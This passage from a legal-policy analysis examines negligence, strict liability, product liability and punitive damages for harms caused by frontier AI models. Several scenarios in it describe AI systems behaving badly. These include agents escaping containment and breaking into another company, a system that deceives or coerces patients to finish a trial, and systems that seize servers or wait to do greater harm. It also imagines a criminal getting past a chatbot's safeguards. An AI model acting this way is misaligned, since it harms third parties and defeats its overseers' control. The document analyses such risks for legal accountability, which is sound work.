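Ramakrishnan proposes that courts should let juries infer that a developer was careless if its model does something that would be a serious crime or deliberate tort if a person did it, or that violates a clear expectation of safety. Negligence law already allows a similar inference, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), for accidents that ordinarily happen only when somebody has been careless. If a chatbot urged a user to kill himself, for example, the jury could find the developer negligent without further evidence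 of what it had done wrong. In a stronger version of the proposal, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Either version would make some cases cheaper to bring, but courts would first have to agree to extend the existing rule to AI models.

Proving causation may be another obstacle. If a model gives dangerous advice after its developer skipped a round of safety tests, the injured user has to show that the tests would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix it or hold the model back. Gabriel Weil, who advocates stricter rules, argues that this will often be too hard because nobody can trace the failure through the model's inner workings.

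Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules on causation when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. If a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, courts may presume that the user would have heeded a warning. Courts are also more lenient about causation when the carelessness is plain. In a 1962 case, a man fell overboard from a ship, and the crew did not notice until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain chose not to attempt a rescue. Nobody could show that a search would probably have saved the man, but the court of appeals awarded full damages.

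This is a good answer to the claim that negligence law cannot handle causal uncertainty. It is less reassuring to someone deciding whether to sue, because judges have discretion over how far to relax the rules. It also doesn't help victims who never discover that an AI model was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a woman whose bank login is stolen by a criminal using AI, and who may have no idea that AI was involved.

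### A criminal gets past the safeguards

Suppose a criminal uses prompts to bypass a hosted chatbot's safeguards, then uses the chatbot to help cut off a city's electricity for a week. Hospital patients die, and shops and factories lose stock.

The victims could probably prove that this kind of harm was foreseeable, because experts have warned about it and leading developers publicly promised in 2023 to test their models for misuse and national security risks. Some states might still refuse to hold a company liable for the criminal's act.

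Breach would be harder to prove. A successful trick shows only that the safeguards were imperfect, and no developer can promise perfect ones. The victims would need more evidence, for example that competitors had a safeguard that would have blocked this request, or that the developer knew about the weakness and didn't fix it even though a fix was cheap.

To prove causation, the victims would have to show that the criminal used the company's model, which its usage records might confirm, and that better safeguards would have stopped him. The developer could reply that he would have used another company's model or managed without one. If the victims had a strong case that the developer breached its duty, a court might let the jury decide whether better safeguards would have stopped him.

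Even victims who proved all of this might not recover all their losses. Businesses that lost only revenue would face the limits on claims for financial loss. The scientists' standard has no exception for very large harms, but Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit liability in such cases because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

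Ramakrishnan describes the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents as the first known case of a misaligned model escaping from a frontier company that had deployed it only internally, and causing trouble outside the company. No customer had asked for the break-in, and no criminal had taken control of the system.

Hugging Face could make a strong argument that the harm was foreseeable. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had described a model under test that produces a computer worm, which then escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and damages machines around the world. In their example researchers had asked for the worm, but the general danger that something escapes a test and harms other people's computers is the same. A company that builds a contained environment presumably knows that what is inside might escape, or might do harm if it did.

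Proving breach would require evidence of how OpenAI had secured the test and what better security would have cost, and a court could order the company to hand over its records. The break-in would also be evidence under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, because hacking is a crime when a person does it. Under an older version of *res ipsa loquitur*, courts consider whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks control is generally of little use in identifying negligence by the developers of these models, but it fits a closed test better than a public release. Only OpenAI decided how to run the test, and tighter containment would not have deprived any customer of a useful service.

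Causation should be easier to prove than in the case of the city's electricity, because no criminal's decision intervened between the developer's conduct and the harm. If Hugging Face could identify a reasonable barrier that would have contained the agents, it would show both what OpenAI should have done and that doing it would have prevented the harm.

The claim could still fail if tort law does not cover the kind of damage Hugging Face suffered. Ramakrishnan discusses a hypothetical model that repeatedly enters a company's database without destroying data or causing other tangible harm, but forces the company to spend heavily on investigating the intrusions and protecting itself. He concludes that present tort law would not compensate the company for those costs. If Hugging Face's losses were mainly of this kind, the company might prove that OpenAI carelessly allowed a foreseeable break-in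 and still recover nothing. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could create a new duty by borrowing from the federal anti-hacking statute.

The scientists' standard is broader than existing negligence law on this point. They did not limit "harms" to the injuries that tort law compensates, so their standard, read literally, would make OpenAI accountable for the cost of the clean-up.

### A failure that nobody had described

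Suppose a voice assistant gradually adopts a rhythm of speech that triggers seizures in a few listeners. No researcher has described such an effect, and no company tests for it.

The first person to have a seizure could probably show that the assistant had caused it, if doctors could reproduce the effect or if enough other listeners had suffered it. She would have much more trouble showing that the harm was foreseeable. The description "a product injures its user" is too general, since it would cover every accident, and the developer had no reason to expect the specific harm, that speech from an AI model would cause a seizure. She also could not name a precaution that a careful company would have taken. Choi says that the reasonable developer need not incorporate cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice, and here there was no research at all. Her claim would probably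 fail under both negligence law and the scientists' standard, and she would bear the loss unless some form of liability without fault applied.

Once the developer had received credible reports of seizures like hers, another one would be foreseeable, and the developer could act to prevent it by warning users, changing the voice or withdrawing the product. If it did nothing for six months, people injured in that time would have a much better claim than she would.

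### When the wrong is releasing the system

The scientists' standard is difficult to apply because frontier models are expected to behave in some surprising ways. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), one of the papers they cited, had already named an "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" and warned that a developer may not know all the harms it needs to guard against once a model is in use. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues added a clause on unpredictable systems, which works only if a court can treat deploying such a system as careless in itself.

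Weil doubts that negligence law allows this. According to Ramakrishnan, he argues that courts in negligence cases look for a specific precaution the defendant should have taken, and do not ask whether the defendant should have carried on the activity at all. If scientists cannot yet predict or prevent a failure, a court cannot say what the developer should have done.

Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong, because the developer could also have chosen not to release the model. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania case in which the court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also quotes a British judge, Lord Reid, who said in 1951 that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Courts don't treat every risky choice as negligent.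 For example, they would not call a driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier route to the shops, although every extra mile endangers pedestrians. Ramakrishnan thinks ordinary social norms excuse that driver, but not a company that releases a dangerous AI system it cannot make safe.

Ramakrishnan says he found no lawsuit in which a developer argued that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, a defence he thinks would invite punitive damages. In each case he found, the company instead said it had taken reasonable precautions. This is only modest evidence, because the early cases he discusses mostly concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or violence, a danger developers could easily foresee.

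Ramakrishnan has the better argument on the principle, since a decision to release a product can be negligent. But *Lance* concerned a company that knew or should have known how harmful its drug was. The developer of an unpredictable model may know only that something could go wrong, not what or how badly. Courts can also decline to hear a claim that merely making a product was negligent if they think the claim raises wider social questions.

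The Hand test gives a rough idea of where the limit would fall. When the only effective precaution is to keep a model off the market, the burden of precaution (B) is everything people would lose without the model. Suppose a model would bring $3 billion in benefits to its users and the public, and carries an expected loss of $50 million from failures nobody can specify. Releasing it would not be careless, but it would be if the expected loss were $5 billion, even if the developer had run every test it could think of. The scientists' addition would thus mainly affect systems that are very dangerous or not very useful. It would do less for people injured by an unpredictable system that most of society wants, and doubtful cases would again depend on an estimate of the unknown risk.

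### The incentive not to look

Bengio and colleagues wrote that liability, together with evaluations and safety cases, can "create much-needed incentives to invest in safety". A serious objection is that liability can also make developers reluctant to look for dangers. If a company tests a model and records a hazard, lawyers for an injured person may later use the record to prove that the harm was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan adds that the same record can help prove causation and can expose the company to punitive damages for knowingly taking the risk. The public would lose a great deal if companies stopped looking, because most of the people who understand frontier models best work for their developers.

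Avoiding tests is also legally risky for a company, because skipping the industry's usual tests is itself evidence of negligence. A careful developer can also use its test results to defend itself, as OpenAI did when the family of Adam Raine sued it, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the teenager's suicide. But these pressures mainly encourage a company to run the tests its competitors run, and give it much less reason to look for dangers nobody else has thought of.

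Lawsuits can also reveal hidden information, because a claimant who has to prove carelessness has a reason to find out how the company made its decisions. Raine's family alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch its model before a rival's. OpenAI says its testing was thorough. The suit brought questions about the company's internal decisions into public view, but only after Raine had died.

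Another suggestion is to hold developers liable regardless of fault, so that a record of known risks would no longer decide the case. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention this as an option for certain risks. Ramakrishnan considers it a partial solution at best, because such a record could still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. The record could also help the victim prove that the model caused the injury, and a company that must pay regardless of fault has even more to lose from that evidence.

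Legislatures could change the incentive more directly. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document risks, or treating such work as evidence of reasonable care. Ramakrishnan suggests that a company that harms someone should pay extra damages if it failed to disclose the incident or had not hired credible independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not having hired such investigators. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, recommend disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers. Such protection could help outsiders find dangers that a developer would prefer not to look for.

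Nobody has measured how much the fear of lawsuits reduces safety research at AI companies. OpenAI's published warnings about biological threats show that this fear doesn't suppress every damaging finding, but outsiders cannot know how many tests a company chose not to run. Ramakrishnan doubts that changing liability alone can solve the problem, and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate their risks and should give independent parties the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt.

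## Strict liability for catastrophic harm

Under negligence law, a developer that took every precaution a court is likely to demand would owe nothing to the victims if its model still killed people. The consensus paper's standard leads to the same result if the developer could not reasonably have prevented the harm. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, thinks this makes a fault standard too weak for frontier AI. He set out his alternative in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in January 2024, between the two versions of the consensus paper.

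Weil bases his case for strict liability on what a victim must otherwise prove. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the paper, he says that a claimant must identify a reasonable course of action that would have prevented the injury, and that not building or deploying the system does not count. If nobody yet knows how to prevent a kind of failure, the claimant cannot meet this requirement. Weil wrote that other scholars contested his account of existing law only "on the margin". Ramakrishnan has since contested it more seriously, arguing that a release can itself be negligent. Even if Ramakrishnan is right, someone injured by a model that most people find useful would struggle to prove that a careful company would not have released it.

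The next premise is that some risk remains after reasonable care. In his Noema essay, Weil quotes a letter in which Anthropic opposed parts of a California safety bill and called AI safety a "nascent field" whose best practices were still the subject of original research. If that is right, a developer could follow every current best practice and still release a model that helps someone attack a city's power grid. Weil contrasts this with nuclear power, where engineers know how to run a plant safely. Few people would deny that this remaining risk exists for frontier models, but nobody knows how large it is.

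Weil's last premise is that a developer will take too much risk if it does not bear the remaining risk itself. Suppose a company has adopted every safeguard a court is likely to demand, and its new model still has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected cost is $100 million, and negligence law leaves the public to bear it. If the release would earn the company $80 million and benefit nobody else, the company would profit from a decision with an expected net cost to society of $20 million. Under strict liability, the company would instead expect to lose $20 million.

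The company might then wait six months for better tools to inspect the model. If the delay cost $20 million and cut the risk to 0.4 per cent, the expected harm would fall to $40 million, and the release would leave the company $20 million better off.

A well-informed court could require the same delay under negligence law, because the delay costs less than the harm it averts, but the victims would have to prove both percentages. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said the main advantage of liability is that nobody has to know in advance which steps would make a system safe. Liability leaves the companies, which have most of the expertise, to work that out. Weil (2024) adds in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide how much care was reasonable.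 They would still have to decide what caused the harm, which may be just as difficult.

All this depends on the company being able to pay. Because some disasters would cost more than a company could pay, Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

### How much of a dangerous thing to do

The harm an activity does depends on how carefully people do it and how much they do it. In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell showed that negligence law gives people a reason to take care but not to do less of the activity. A careful driver owes nothing for her accidents however many miles she drives, so the law gives her no reason to skip a pointless trip. Under strict liability, she would have to pay for every accident she caused, so she would weigh that risk before each trip.

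Weil makes the same point about his own SUV. If he ran someone over, a court would ask whether he had been speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people.

For AI, the amount of activity includes how many models a company trains and how many copies it runs. Even with reasonable care, each copy of an agent that manages customers' computers might do an expected $2,000 of damage to outsiders a year, while earning its developer $1,500. Under negligence law, the developer would have good reason to run 100,000 copies, which would earn it $150 million while outsiders lost $200 million. Under strict liability, it would have to charge at least $500 more per copy to avoid a loss, and customers who didn't think the agent was worth the higher price would stop using it.

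Ramakrishnan's argument that a release can be negligent addresses only part of this problem. A jury might find that a company should not have released an agent at all, but seems very unlikely to find that the company should have run 60,000 copies instead of 100,000.

Shavell's argument for strict liability is strongest when victims can do little to protect themselves, as with people who catch an engineered virus. It is weaker when a business gives an AI agent access to the only copy of its accounts. If the developer had to pay for every such loss, its customers would have less reason to make backups.

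### The tests for an abnormally dangerous activity

Courts could introduce strict liability for frontier AI without a new statute by ruling it an abnormally dangerous activity. A judge, not a jury, would make that decision, as Weil explained in the AXRP interview. If one company built a model, another modified it and a third sold it, the judge would have to decide which of them had done something abnormally dangerous. Negligence law would apply to the rest.

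The Restatement (Third) of Torts applies strict liability to activities that are not in common usage and that create a foreseeable and "highly significant" risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

A risk can be highly significant because the harm is unusually likely, unusually severe, or both. In *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), a set of recommendations to Congress, the Future of Life Institute gives the example of a nuclear power plant, where an accident is unlikely but could be terrible. The institute argues that frontier AI also poses a highly significant risk, because many leading researchers and executives have warned of catastrophe and developers cannot foresee everything their systems will do. Weil also thinks the evidence supports this conclusion, but he expects it to be controversial. A judge who doubted the warnings could reasonably reject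 it.

The condition fits some AI disasters better than others. It covers risk that remains when "all actors" take reasonable care, and a terrorist who asks a model for help with a weapon is not taking reasonable care. Read literally, the condition might therefore exclude the danger of deliberate misuse, but it would cover the danger that a model does something its developer and users never wanted. The "physical harm" requirement also excludes an agent that causes only financial loss, such as by emptying bank accounts.

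Weil considers it clear that training a frontier model is not an activity in common usage, because it takes so much computing power that very few companies can do it. A developer could reply that few companies run electricity grids either, yet almost everyone uses electricity. This reply is stronger for deploying models than for training them.

Many courts still use an older test from the Restatement (Second), which lists six factors for the judge to weigh.

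| Factor | Training and deploying a frontier model |
|---|---|
| A high degree of risk | Disputed, because nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe |
| Harm that is likely to be great | Favours strict liability if the predicted disasters are realistic |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Favours strict liability for unpredictable failures, less so where known safeguards work |
| The activity is uncommon | Favours strict liability for training, less clearly for deployment |
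| The place is unsuitable | Hardly matters, since a model can do harm far from the data centre |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Favours the developers of widely useful models |

Of these factors, judges often give the most weight to whether reasonable care would have made the activity safe enough. If it would have, they see no need to go beyond negligence. A developer that defends a negligence claim by saying that nobody could have prevented the failure is therefore giving evidence that its activity is abnormally dangerous. If it says instead that good safeguards remove the danger, the victims will ask why its own safeguards failed.

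Even so, courts would probably refuse to treat AI development as abnormally dangerous. In a forum discussion, Weil quoted his paper's concession that treating any software project this way would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation". He does not expect courts to adopt it by applying existing doctrine mechanically, but he thinks they should adopt it if the evidence of extinction risk persuades them.

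Courts also cannot announce a rule until they have a case to decide. If AI advances very quickly, the first ruling might come too late to affect how companies train and release their models. For both reasons, Weil thinks legislation would be better, and courts' reluctance is a much weaker objection to a statute than to a change made by judges.

### Benefits that developers do not collect

Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability can keep useful products off the market would also apply to a statute. Ramakrishnan worries especially about powerful AI functions, including those people could use to defend themselves. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps hospitals repair their systems and helps criminals break into them. Under strict liability, the developer might have to pay for the break-ins without being paid for every attack the hospitals avoided. The developer might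 therefore keep the model private even if the model prevented more damage than it caused.

Weil proposes subsidizing the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. If a socially useful product earned its developer $500,000 but carried an expected liability of $1 million, a subsidy of slightly more than $500,000 would keep it on the market. Weil regards freedom from liability as a badly targeted subsidy, and he is right that it gives most to the companies that impose the most risk on others. He also points out that Congress already spends billions of dollars subsidizing AI.

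But a government would have to identify these products and estimate benefits that nobody pays for, which is about as hard as estimating the risk. Lawmakers might also pass the liability rule and never fund the subsidy. Weil claims that strict liability discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. This holds only if the subsidy is in place or if developers and their customers receive most of the benefits themselves.

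### Product liability and the need for a defect

Product liability is less of a compromise than it might seem, because a victim has to prove a defect, and proving a design defect can be much like proving negligence. Ball notes in Hyperdimensional that the 1998 Restatement on product liability recommended judging designs by weighing their risks against their usefulness. A victim would normally have to describe a safer design that the developer could reasonably have used. If nobody knows how to build one, Weil's problem arises again.

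In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that any state legislature can adopt or change. The institute argues in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) that courts are unsure whether product liability covers AI models, so the bill would declare frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers.

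The victim would still have to prove a defect, which a court would judge by how well the developer had tested the model, whether its safeguards could withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them, and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time. These are largely the questions a court would ask in a negligence case. The bill's rules on evidence would help victims more. Developers would have to keep test results and records of the model's behaviour for at least six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a company that failed to produce them. A developer could avoid liability as manufacturer by proving that somebody else had altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm.

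Some versions of product liability could also discourage safety work. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, objects to the rule that a product malfunctions whenever it departs from what its maker evidently intended. Developers tend to write safety measures as absolute goals, such as "do not crash". Under that rule, every crash is a malfunction, however carefully the company designed the system, so the company is liable because it set out to prevent crashes. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". He proposes returning to an older test based on what consumers expect. He argues that consumers who have received an adequate warning do not expect a product to be free of all risk, so an injury would not by itself prove a malfunction.

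Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity would not create this problem. A developer would pay for the harm whether or not it had installed the safety measure, so an effective measure would only reduce the damages it expected to pay. This advantage does not make strict liability the right rule for every use of AI. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the application and the type of harm.

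### The Senate recommendation and the model bill

The Future of Life Institute recommended strict liability to the Senate in June 2024, four weeks after the revised consensus paper appeared in *Science*. It proposed two thresholds based on the number of operations used to train a model. Above about 10²⁵ operations, or for a system of equal capability, it wanted Congress to treat development as abnormally dangerous. Between about 10²³ and 10²⁵, courts would presume a developer negligent if its system caused harm, unless the developer proved otherwise. Specialised systems would stay under the rules of their own field, such as medical law for a system designed only for medical use.

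The two thresholds were meant to match the liability rule to the risk, and they would have protected smaller firms from the strictest form of liability. The presumption of negligence might still have been a heavy burden for a small company, because it would have had to prove in court that it had taken care. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) takes a simpler approach. It proposes strict liability for systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous, but would let developers below a computing threshold return to ordinary fault-based liability if they supplied credible estimates of the computing power they used.

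Two years later, the institute turned its recommendation into a draft law for the states. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, published on 24 July, presented the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so victims would not have to persuade a judge that they met either Restatement test. Strict liability would apply only if a model caused at least one of these results:

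- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial physical injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months

A court could add up the deaths and injuries caused by all of a developer's models over twelve months, so a chatbot that caused 100 separate suicides in a year would meet the threshold. This is a broader idea of catastrophe than the bill's title suggests. Adding up harms this way could also leave early victims unsure of their rights, because the family of the first person to die would not know whether 99 more deaths would follow.

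Existing law would continue to apply to harms below the thresholds. For example, the bill would not help the first few people to have seizures caused by a voice assistant. The thresholds would probably also exclude the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, unless it did far more damage than an ordinary intrusion. The bill does cover models still in development, so OpenAI would not be protected just because it was running a test.

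*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) similarly limits strict liability to serious events. Its suggested criteria include the amount of damage, the type of technical failure and the use of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Some of these criteria concern how the harm came about, rather than just the number of deaths or the financial loss.

### Who would pay

The model bill would make companies liable if they had carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and also developed or controlled a frontier model. The figure is in square brackets to show that each state can choose its own. The frontier model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and to cause harm on the scale that the bill covers.

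The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary describes the computing threshold as applying to the model, but in the bill it applies to the developer. A company that had once trained a very large model could therefore be strictly liable for a smaller one trained with far less computing power. A new company that built an equally dangerous small model, but had never trained a large one, would not be liable under the bill.

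The bill exempts almost all small companies, few of which could pay for a catastrophe. It also exempts cloud providers, suppliers of data and software tools, accredited universities, users, and companies that build products on a frontier model. The exemptions do not apply to a company that the developer controls. The definition of a developer excludes investors without day-to-day authority over the models. All these parties could still be liable under other laws. For example, a clinic that carelessly used a model to choose drug doses could face a negligence claim. The bill might also affect small companies indirectly, since a developer that expected large claims could raise its prices or refuse to sell them its most capable models.

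If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, they would be jointly and severally liable, and would divide the cost according to how much of the harm each had caused.

The exemption for users is harder to assess, because many catastrophes would begin with a person who wanted to do harm. The institute's summary mentions a model that helps develop a biological weapon, so the bill evidently covers some deliberate misuse. A terrorist would remain liable under other laws but could hardly compensate 100 families. Weil also argues that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards that block some harmful uses and leave the useful ones.

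This is a good reason to make a developer pay when better safeguards could have stopped the attack. It is less persuasive when the model gave only ordinary help, such as teaching the attacker to program. The bill does not define what it means for a model to "cause" a harm, and it excludes a developer only if its contribution was so remote that no reasonable jury could call it a legally sufficient cause, so a developer could face an enormous claim for teaching a lawful skill. Ball would instead protect developers that join his regulatory scheme from tort claims over user misuse, but not from other tort claims. A rule between the two could require that the model gave the attacker substantial help that was not readily available elsewhere.

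### Beyond the scientists' two conditions

Strict liability removes the scientists' condition that the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm. Weil's version keeps part of the foreseeability condition, since a developer would be liable for foreseeable harms that arise from what makes the activity dangerous. The model bill removes that condition too, except for models whose weights the developer has published. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model had "acted unexpectedly".

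The scientists' 2024 addition about unpredictable systems is narrower than strict liability, because it covers only harm the developer could have prevented. Their separate proposal on safety claims could make a careful developer liable, but only if a claim it had made turned out to be false.

The model bill is narrower than the consensus paper in that it applies only above a minimum amount of harm. If a careless developer's model destroyed $5 million of factory equipment, the developer would be accountable under the paper's standard, while the bill would leave the case to existing law. But if a model destroyed $10 billion of property although its developer had taken every reasonable precaution, the developer would owe the full amount under the bill and nothing under the paper's standard, which covers only harms that can reasonably be foreseen and prevented.

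## Punitive damages and insurance for harms too large to pay for

If a developer owed $10 billion under the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill but had only $2 billion, most of the victims' losses would go unpaid. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. A large enough disaster would make even a very rich company judgment-proof, under the scientists' fault-like standard as well as under strict liability.

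In a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell analysed how this affects safety. A firm can lose no more than everything it owns, so it has no financial reason to consider losses above that amount. Suppose a developer could pay at most $50 billion, and its new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss to society is $100 million, but the firm expects to pay only $5 million because its payment is capped at $50 billion. A $20 million safeguard that removed the risk would be worthwhile for society, but it would cost the firm $15 million more than it saved.

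The firm also has no financial reason to make a disaster smaller if the smaller one would still bankrupt it. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the firm, so it would choose the more dangerous release because it is more profitable.

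In the AXRP interview, Gabriel Weil described three kinds of harm for which a court could not in practice make a developer pay. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue. A lesser catastrophe might leave survivors but no working courts. Finally, if a model killed a million people, the courts might still be open, but the damages would exceed the company's assets and any plausible insurance policy. As Weil understood it, existing policies tended to stop at about $10 billion. That would pay for roughly 1,000 deaths at $10 million each, the value US regulators assign to a life when they weigh costs and benefits.

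Making several companies jointly liable would not help much. Weil estimated, in a reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that joint liability would raise the largest loss that could be paid for by less than a factor of ten.

### Whether negligence law copes better

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law gives a nearly insolvent firm better incentives than strict liability does. Under negligence, a careful developer may escape liability altogether, so it still gains from extra precautions. He adds that a company's lawyers can tell its executives that good testing might save the company from bankruptcy, an argument they could not make under strict liability.

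His own figures suggest that this advantage is real but limited. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer has $5 billion in assets and can choose among three safety regimes to reduce its 2 per cent risk of a $200 billion catastrophe. Under strict liability, the basic regime would be cheapest for the firm. It costs $10 million and leaves a 1 per cent chance of losing the $5 billion, for a total expected cost of $60 million. The advanced regime costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5 per cent chance of the same loss, for a total of $75 million. Under negligence law, however, the firm would owe no damages if a court accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care. That regime would then cost it only $50 million, so the firm would choose it.

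Neither rule would give the firm a financial reason to buy the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, because a 2 per cent chance of losing $5 billion is an expected loss of only $100 million. Society would gain far more than the regime costs, but the firm has too few assets at risk to justify buying it. Even if a court insisted on the comprehensive regime, the firm might adopt only the basic one, since risking bankruptcy would be cheaper.

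### Paying for a disaster that did not happen

Weil proposes making the developer pay earlier, when its model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. In his main example, a company tells an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Several hundred of them fall ill and sue.

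Ordinary damages would compensate these patients. Weil would add punitive damages because the accident is evidence that the company had risked a far worse outcome. The company presumably believed that the system would behave as intended. It was wrong, and it probably could not have ruled out that the system would wait for a chance to do much greater harm. Courts could not collect damages after harm on that scale, so Weil wants the company to pay for having risked it.

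Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the punitive damages that each claimant would receive:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- **S** is the claimant's share of the punitive damages.
- **N** is the expected harm for which nobody could make the developer pay, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system.
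- **CP** is the claimant's compensation for the injury.
- **CT** is all the payable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause.
- **EP** measures how closely the claimant's kind of injury is connected with the unpayable risk. If precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve the unpayable risk, EP is 1. If they would cut the unpayable risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
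- **EA** is the average of that measure over all the payable harms.

The last fraction is meant to stop developers from preventing only the embarrassing accidents. A company might add a filter that catches lies in messages to patients but leaves the system just as likely to deceive people elsewhere. Fewer patients would be injured, but the danger of a catastrophe would be the same. Weil wants such a company to pay less in compensation but still expect to pay as much in punitive damages.

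In a simplified example, the developer with $50 billion would leave $950 billion of a $1 trillion catastrophe unpaid. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the uncovered expected loss (N) is $95 million. Suppose only one kind of payable accident is possible, so that EP and EA are equal. It has a 1 in 100 chance of happening and would cause $200 million of harm, so CT is $2 million. If it happens, the formula multiplies $95 million by 100, and the victims receive $9.5 billion in punitive damages, which the firm can pay. Before it releases the model, the firm expects to pay 1 per cent of that $9.5 billion, which equals the uncovered expected loss of $95 million.

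If the chance of the accident stays at 1 in 100 while the catastrophe becomes more likely, the award soon exceeds what the firm has:

| Chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe | Uncovered expected loss | Punitive award after the accident | Can a firm with $50 billion pay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $95 million | $9.5 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $950 million | $95 billion | No |
| 1 in 100 | $9.5 billion | $950 billion | No |

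Weil's remedy works for this firm and this catastrophe only if the accident is at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe. It therefore works best for remote risks and fails for the most dangerous systems, whose developers most need to be careful.

The risk of human extinction is even harder to cover. Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction, whose developer should pay a millionth of the value of human extinction. If eight billion lives are valued at $10 million each and future generations are ignored, that comes to $80 billion. The firm in the illustration could not pay this even if a warning accident were certain.

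Weil defines CT as expected harm but says that a jury need only work out how much payable harm the system has actually done. In the illustration, the actual harm is $200 million, the same as the victims' compensation, so the punitive award would be $95 million instead of $9.5 billion. With a 1 in 100 chance of having to pay it, the firm would expect to lose less than $1 million. Actual harm is a good substitute for expected harm when a system injures people so often that the total is predictable. For a rare accident, the jury must estimate how likely both the accident and the catastrophe were.

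### If no warning comes

The remedy depends on a connection between small accidents and large ones. Weil thinks several kinds of dangerous system might reveal that they are dangerous. A system with a narrow goal, such as finishing its clinical trial, may deceive people even if they will find out later. Another might try to seize resources before it could succeed, defraud people online, and take over a server before anyone shut it down.

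A more capable system could behave well until it was able to do enormous damage. Weil accepts that his approach would deter developers too little if such disasters come without smaller accidents first. His rule of thumb in Noema is that with 1,000 warning accidents for every unpayable catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten warnings the limit falls to ten times that loss. If warnings prove rare, he would consider requiring government approval for AI systems, much as the US Food and Drug Administration approves drugs.

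The scheme can work before any developer has paid an award. If a statute announces the rule in advance, the expectation of an award may be enough to make developers careful. But executives have to believe that a warning accident is likely, and those who think their systems are safe won't expect an accident or a catastrophe.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face looks like the sort of case Weil had in mind, because OpenAI's agents did something nobody had asked for and people then stopped them. A court that adopted his approach would ask what probability OpenAI should have assigned to a similar failure doing vastly more harm. But the court might never reach that question, because punitive damages ordinarily depend on a successful claim for the underlying injury. Hugging Face might have no such claim if its only loss was the cost of investigating and cleaning up. Some of the most informative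 accidents may cause no injury that tort law recognises.

### What a jury would have to estimate

A jury would have to estimate the expected harm from a disaster that never happened. Weil suggests that researchers use tests called model evaluations to examine each route by which a system might cause a catastrophe. For each route, they would estimate the probability that the system could cause the catastrophe, and the probability that it would if it could. If there were a 1 per cent chance that a system could take over a power grid, and a 1 per cent chance that a capable system would try, the combined probability would be 1 in 10,000. The jury would multiply each route's combined probability by the harm that would result, then add the results. The total is a minimum, because the researchers may have missed some routes.

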